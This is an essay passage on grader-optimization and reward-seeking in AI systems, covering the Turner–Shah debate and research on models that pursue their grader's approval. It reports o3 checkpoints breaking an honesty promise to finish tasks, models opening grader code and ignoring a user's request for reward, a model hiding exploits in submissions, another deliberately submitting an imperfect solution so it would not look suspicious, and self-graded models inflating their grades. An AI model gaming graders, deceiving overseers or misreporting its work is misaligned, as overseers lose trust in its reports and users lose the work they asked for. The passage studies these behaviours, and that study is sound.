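Value-child can still make serious mistakes. One commenter imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that this could happen, and said he was claiming only that value-child doesn't look for such errors on purpose.

Turner also allowed that one of an agent's values might mislead another. For example, a desire for luxury might appeal to the agent's altruism by stressing how much buying a golden laptop would help the economy. So an agent that doesn't aim at high grades overall can still contain a part that exploits another part's judgment. He expects sufficiently smart agents to settle these conflicts through a kind of bargain among their values.

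### A program that values diamonds

Turner's sketch of a diamond-valuing agent applies to a machine his point about choosing the most fun of five plans. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and considers five changes at a time. It keeps a changed plan $p'$ if

$$D\big(W(p')\big) > D\big(W(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the current plan, $W$ is the world model's prediction of a plan's consequences, and $D$ is the diamond shard's score for them. (The printed code mistakenly predicts the consequences of $p$ again instead of $p'$, but the intent is clear.)

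Suppose the agent expects its current plan to yield 3 diamonds, and expects the first two proposed changes to make that 2 and 5. The agent keeps the second change and asks for new proposals to improve the revised plan, without checking whether one of the other three proposals would have yielded 9. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, then carries out the plan.

This code surprised Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, because it looked to him like a standard grader-optimizer. The part that proposes changes seems to exist only to find ones that $D$ will score highly. If the code is a grader-optimizer, then Turner has described an alignment approach that includes one and could plausibly work.

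Turner answered by comparing the program to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its loss. This is not equivalent to picking at random from all the networks with the lowest possible loss. As evidence, he cited a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that reached a lower loss by learning from a larger model than by training directly, so direct training had evidently missed a better setting of the same weights.

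This comparison shows that the program searches less thoroughly than one that examines every possible plan. But an agent could also search locally for plans that fool a grader, so we can't infer what an agent is searching for from how thoroughly it searches.

### Swapping diamonds for the grader's output

Shah also asked what change would turn the program into a grader-optimizer. Turner's first answer was to replace the diamond shard with one that values the output of a diamond grader. Shah wrote out both versions, one that queries the world model for the number of diamonds a plan would produce and one that queries it for what the diamond grader would output.

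The table shows how this could affect two plans, with made-up numbers.

| Plan | Diamonds predicted | Weak grader's predicted output | Careful grader's predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a diamond press | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fill a warehouse with glass that looks like diamonds | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that counts diamonds runs the press, while an agent that wants a high grade from the weak grader fills the warehouse with glass to trick it. But if the grader can also examine the second agent's reasoning, it can detect the trick, so that agent runs the press too.

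Shah argued that both versions choose plans by the output of some predictive model, and that both depend on this model to detect deceptive plans. Whether the swap is disastrous therefore depends on how well the grader detects deception. But the example also supports part of Turner's case, because the agent that counts diamonds uses all its knowledge of glass when it scores the plan. For the agent that aims at a high output, that knowledge doesn't help catch fakes unless the grader has it too, and the agent can even use it to make better fakes.

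Turner added that the swap would change not only the score but also the part that proposes plans, because training shapes that part too. He compared a vegan activist with a businessman, who judge plans differently and also think of different plans, because they have spent years pursuing different things. An agent reinforced for raising the grader's output would have learned tricks for doing so and might readily propose studying the grader's code, an idea that would rarely occur to an agent reinforced for making diamonds.

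Shah accepted this but said it changed the argument. If the difference comes from past reinforcement, Turner has to compare how engineers would train each agent to show that one is safer. Shah had already asked why training would produce value-child and not "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. Almost-value-child might enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. In the diamond example, a trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, and the agent could come to value pictures.

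A grader in the training process can therefore cause trouble for either agent. The diamond-valuing agent may have an advantage, because the grader has to be reliable only while training forms the agent's values, whereas a grader-optimizer keeps testing its grader with new plans for as long as it runs. Shah replied that an agent with good values can also ruin itself as it becomes smarter, much as many people might if they could edit their own brains. He added that a good grader would reject plans that made the agent more intelligent without also improving the grader.

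Turner and Shah didn't reach agreement. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line. Shah wanted a definition that excluded the diamond program, included agents that act to win a person's approval, and explained why only those agents were likely to cause disaster. He said he had no coherent concept that did this. Turner guessed that they mostly disagreed about how hard it is to give an agent good direct values compared with making a grader-optimizer behave well, a question no definition can settle.

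### Whose errors count

Byrnes raised a related objection. Suppose a programmer wants an AI system to make diamonds, and the system learns to value diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's. The system may find a method that it considers excellent but the programmer considers a loophole. The same conflict arises when the system aims at the output of a grader that misunderstands diamonds. In Byrnes's view, the conflict seems to disappear in the first case only because the programmer's perspective is no longer being considered.

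Turner answered a similar objection by saying that if he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for ways their tastes differ. This point about motives is reasonable, because an agent that values the wrong kind of crystal gains nothing from moving further from its programmer's concept, whereas a grader-optimizer can gain from every new error it finds in the grader.

But an agent can do harm without seeking out the difference. If it pursues the wrong crystal with great skill, it may use resources that people need for something else. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner acknowledged that a value-child with bad values would kill you, and that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without its risks. So the argument shows at most that aiming at grades adds a danger, and it leaves the problem of instilling the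 right values unsolved.

Byrnes also tried to clear up the dispute by separating two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people do what feels like a good idea to them, which is nearly true by definition. The second is that people think about how to make their own thoughts feel good and do whatever achieves that, which is true of hedonists but false of many people. Turner replied that he found nothing to disagree with, since he had never objected to agents that do what feels like a good idea to them.

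Any agent that uses a grader acts on the grader's evaluations. To want high evaluations separately from wanting diamonds, the agent must also have a model of the world that includes the grader as something its plans can affect. Having such a model isn't enough, because a careful value-child also thinks about his own judgment in order to protect it.

### Where AlphaZero falls

Turner's definitions don't mention AlphaZero, so the answer here is an inference from them. In December 2022 he clarified that a grader-optimizer's main or only aim is a high grade. Taken literally, this could include AlphaZero, because its search favours moves with high average scores, and with many simulations those scores largely determine the move.

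While trying to answer Shah, Turner suggested another definition, in which a grader-optimizer plans over how the grader would evaluate an outcome, instead of only using the grader to favour or reject a plan. This definition excludes AlphaZero, because AlphaZero searches through board positions and its search tree does not represent the value network as something that might be wrong. AlphaZero therefore has no way to look for positions that the network overrates, as distinct from good positions.

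Its behaviour at the end of a game fits the second definition better. Suppose the value network scores a line of play at 0.9, but a deeper search finds that the line leads to a forced loss, which scores −1 under the rules. The search then avoids that line. An agent that wanted high outputs from the value network would have no reason to care about the loss.

Training works in the same direction, because the value network learns from the real results of games. If engineers instead rewarded the program for reaching positions that a frozen value network scored highly, regardless of who won, Turner's point about plan proposals suggests that the policy head would learn to find the network's mistakes.

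AlphaZero therefore uses its value network without aiming at high grades from it. It pursues a high score under the rules, but the rules of chess define winning, so the score can't misrepresent some further goal. MuZero is harder to classify because its search adds up predicted rewards, so it plans over what an outside grader will output. In a video game with a scoring bug, it would exploit the bug if its model predicted enough points from doing so, even if its designers wanted it to finish the level.

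### Changing what a model believes about its grader

MuZero's reward predictor is a model of a grader outside the agent. A language model can have something similar, such as knowledge of what the tests in its training environments check. An internal grader is different. For example, the confidence signal in Cheng and colleagues' experiments scores the model's own answer and may have nothing to do with who marks it. A full grader-optimizer would need to predict its grades, so its model of the outside grader would also serve as an internal grader. But a model that only leans towards what graders score highly could follow a remembered fact, such as "the grader gives higher scores for double quotes", without scoring its options.

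Most evidence on whether trained models pursue the score concerns graders outside the model. In ordinary tests, a model that aims at high grades behaves the same way as one that aims to do what its developers intended, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

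They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One set of documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and an opposing authority that prefers the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI system following either preference, so the model had no such behavior to imitate. The opposing authority was the community of people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a low-profile comparison, a made-up EU law.

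The researchers chose style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They then measured how often each copy used a given style. If $R_1$ is the rate when the grader prefers it and $R_2$ is the rate when the opposing authority does, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and can't move much further.

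Both parts of the contrast are necessary. In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred from that description what the others wanted. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please.

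They then tested checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so. In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader.

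| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. After learning this, the model usually kept its promise, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed.

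A later checkpoint might just be better at absorbing new information, which would widen any existing gap. The coding experiments make this explanation less likely. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, although the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

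Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests for reward also made it much more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. The documents shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the ordinary model.

These results weaken the view that reward only strengthens habits and never becomes something the model pursues. A habit of completing tasks by any means wouldn't reverse when the model came to believe something new about its grader. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can behave in ways that get high reward without representing reward, and they count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

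This is still a weaker property than grader-optimization. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding further modification. A model could also give the grader's preferences a lot of weight in coding tasks and very little in conversation. Because the documents stated what the grader wanted, the model could follow them without looking for the grader's errors, the behavior that worries Turner most. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so these rates may not apply to the o3 model OpenAI released.

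### Models that look for their graders

Some models look for ways to exploit the grading. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. They also searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of samples. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user's request.

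The paper describes similar behaviour in two models. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct labels for a task without authorization, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

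According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Simple habits of doing the task don't easily explain these cases, because the models gathered information about the grading and acted on it. But an agent may study a grader for reasons other than getting a high grade. When the instructions are vague, for example, an agent that wants to do the task properly may check the tests to see what counts as success. The model that ignored the user's request for an odd number is a clearer case of aiming at high grades, because it knew what the user wanted and chose the reward instead.

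What a model writes about graders can mislead in the other direction too. When told in prompts that users and graders had different preferences, some models recognized that they were being tested. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The same problem could arise from telling the Llama model in a prompt that a new judge penalizes refusals, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues taught models about the grader through documents.

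Activations can also reveal thoughts about graders that a model doesn't write down. The same paper summarizes two findings from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could tell which environments were easier to exploit. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

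The steering result suggests that the model used its representation of an outside grader, but it doesn't show that the model computes a grade for each option. Steering can also lower reward by disrupting the model's processing in general. Comparing the result with equally strong steering in unrelated directions would help rule out general disruption.

### Rewarding a model for its own grades

If engineers let a model set its own reward, the outside grader and the model's own evaluation are the same. Africa and Ting (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* After each answer, the model gave itself a grade $g$ from 0 to 1, and REINFORCE used $g$ as the reward. In a comparison condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward came from an external check of the answer.

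*Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting prove that if one action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work gives at most $r_{task} < 1$ on average, then

$$Q^*(s, a_{wirehead}) - Q^*(s, a_{task}) \ge 1 - r_{task} > 0$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.2, for example, writing down a perfect grade earns at least 0.8 more. The policy that collects the most reward therefore gives every answer full marks.

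The models moved toward inflating their own grades. When Llama graded its own one-sentence summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was only about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, quality reached about 0.20. Llama's grades were too high by about 0.92 when they affected the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The inflation was much smaller for classifying film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

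This is good evidence that rewarding a high self-grade makes the grade useless as an evaluation. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids that incentive by rewarding its generator for giving itself a grade that matches the verifier's score.

A model can inflate its grades without aiming at high grades. The proof concerns the policy that collects the most reward, and REINFORCE can produce such a policy just by making a high number more probable each time the model writes one. Researchers could test for this aim by using Højmark and colleagues' method to teach the trained model that high self-grades now reduce its reward. If the model then lowered its grades without further reinforcement, a fixed habit of writing high numbers would not explain the change.
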